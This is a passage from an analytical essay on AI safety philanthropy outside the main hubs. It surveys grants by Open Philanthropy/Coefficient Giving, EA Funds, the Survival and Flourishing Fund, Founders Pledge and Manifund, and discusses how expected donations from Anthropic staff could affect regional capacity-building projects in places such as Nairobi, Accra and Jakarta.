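These grants don't show that the funder prefers hubs, since a workspace in London costs more than one in São Paulo, and Muehlhauser says that promising applications for neglected countries are scarce. The short grant descriptions give the purpose of the money, and none mentions timelines.

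A separate Coefficient Giving programme on health and wellbeing provides a much larger sum for poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a call worth $10 million to $30 million for research, policy and field-building, with particular attention to how AI will affect people in low- and middle-income countries. Even $10 million is several times the total of the regional grants above. Applications closed on 21 August 2026. The programme isn't specifically about preventing an AI catastrophe, but a Kenyan policy group that it paid to study AI in hospitals might later advise on other dangers.

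### Other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be an obvious place for a new organiser to apply. It began in 2017, when few others funded AI safety, and it is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes the closure partly to other funders now running large programmes for technical safety, policy, field-building and career changes. Its successor will mainly support technical safety and governance, with some field-building, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund plans to give money early and fast, and to tolerate failure. That would suit a small group in Accra with no track record, if the fund's staff are willing to judge proposals from places they don't know.

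EA Funds also runs the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups and research. Over one nine-and-a-half-month period, it gave $1.39 million to 41 projects, an average of about $34,000 each. At the time, it was tentatively shifting towards community-building that favours no particular cause, so it may add to AI safety capacity only indirectly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34 million in one recent year, about $29 million of it to AI projects. This breakdown by cause doesn't show how much went outside the hubs. The fund brings in temporary grantmakers, who spend a month or two looking into applications. One of them asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. He replied that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while new staff on his team would spend much of their time on strategy and finding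 founders. A regional organiser whom funders aren't seeking out may do better with a funder that responds to applications.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes an argument about timing based on politics. It funded polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions during what it considers a short period of political weakness. It argues that defending them now will cost far less than rebuilding them later, and that other countries can copy them if they survive. This is a good case for protecting a hub first, but Kenya would benefit only if someone there had the skill and money to copy them. Founders Pledge also gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin.

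Manifund lets individuals hand out small sums on its behalf. In April 2025 one of them gave $12,000 in seed funding to AI Governance Exchange, which focuses on China and AI safety.

Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office face a different choice because their development budgets are for poorer countries and would not go to a hub such as Berkeley. A grant from either to a group in Nairobi would therefore be little evidence of when that funder expects transformative AI.

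| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Condor Camp, Brazil | $301,197 | June 2023 | Growing the community that works on global catastrophic risks |
| Open Philanthropy | Condor Camp, Brazil | $652,465 | 2024 | Bringing students together to discuss existential risk |
| Open Philanthropy | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | By 2025 | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
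| Open Philanthropy | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $212,510 | By 2025 | Better information for AI policymakers and researchers |
| Open Philanthropy | Gradient Institute, Australia | $20,000 | 2024 | Australian AI Safety Forum |
| Open Philanthropy | Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp | About $51,000 | August 2023 | Bootcamp |
| Coefficient Giving | Open call on health and wellbeing | $10–30 million planned | 2026 | Helping AI benefit people, especially in poorer countries |
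| Founders Pledge | Future Matters, Berlin | $301,600 | By 2026 | Supporting a nonprofit that runs coordination groups |
| Manifund | AI Governance Exchange, focused on China | $12,000 | April 2025 | Seed funding |

The table is a selection. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the two public agencies may also have made regional grants, so the absence of such grants from the table isn't evidence that these funders turned anyone down.

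### What Anthropic's donors could change

Many funders expect far more money soon, much of it from AI company employees. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. The new Transformative AI Fund is an explicit bet that the money will arrive before there are enough organisations to use it.

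A commenter on Bergal's post wanted capacity-building to start as soon as possible. The commenter argued that once donations from Anthropic's staff arrive, the field will be short of good people and projects to fund, and that capacity-building produces both but takes time. Such work can also lead to further growth in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says Apollo would not exist without MATS.

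The previous section's formula shows how much this could matter for a regional project. On the older split of Kokotajlo's forecast, a ten-year institute with an advantage of 1.5 over hub spending needs to keep 56 percent of its value when late. If so much money reaches the hubs that another dollar there does half as much good, the institute's advantage doubles to 3, and it needs to keep only 12 percent.

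The calculation goes the other way for experienced people, because they become scarcer in the hubs when money is plentiful. If a founder's value in Berkeley doubled, the same regional project's advantage would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and sending her to Jakarta would no longer make sense at any residual value. New money therefore strengthens the case for backing someone who already lives in Jakarta and wouldn't move, but weakens the case for sending veteran founders out of the hubs. The 2026 proposal for new hubs would use both local people and visiting founders. Of all the resources it would need, the visiting founders' time would be the most valuable elsewhere, even if their travel is cheap.

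Grantmakers are scarce as well. Muehlhauser expects a new one to direct more than $30 million in the first year, which is more than $15,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. If checking an unfamiliar group in Accra takes 20 hours, the grantmaker could have directed $300,000 elsewhere, six times the size of a $50,000 grant. Muehlhauser says unspent money usually sits in an account for another year, so the $300,000 would probably be delayed rather than lost. That delay still matters a lot to anyone who thinks there may be only a few years left before transformative AI.

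Small regional grants could therefore remain rare even when money is plentiful. Funders might avoid this by giving a trusted regional organisation a few million dollars to distribute, so that somebody in Nairobi checks the grants. They would have to find that organisation first and would have less control over where the money went.

New groups also can't absorb much money. Ten groups with budgets of $500,000 each would spend $5 million a year, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. But regional communities could supply people, some of whom might later run much larger organisations.

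Abundant money could at least make it safer to start a capacity-building project. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving insure people who leave a job to do so. Anyone who failed and couldn't find decent work would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, for a maximum total of $120,000 to $300,000. The commenter expected most people to find a job within months, so the real cost would be far lower. Founders outside the hubs have fewer safety jobs to fall back on, so the insurance would be worth more to them and the funder would probably have to pay out more often.

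All of this depends on donations that haven't arrived yet. Anthropic's shares could lose much of their value, or its staff could give to other causes. Regional organisers saw the danger of relying on one source of wealth in 2022, when that source disappeared. A funder that expects plenty of money could protect them by paying for several years in advance. A founder in Lagos, for example, would then not have to wait for next year's decision.
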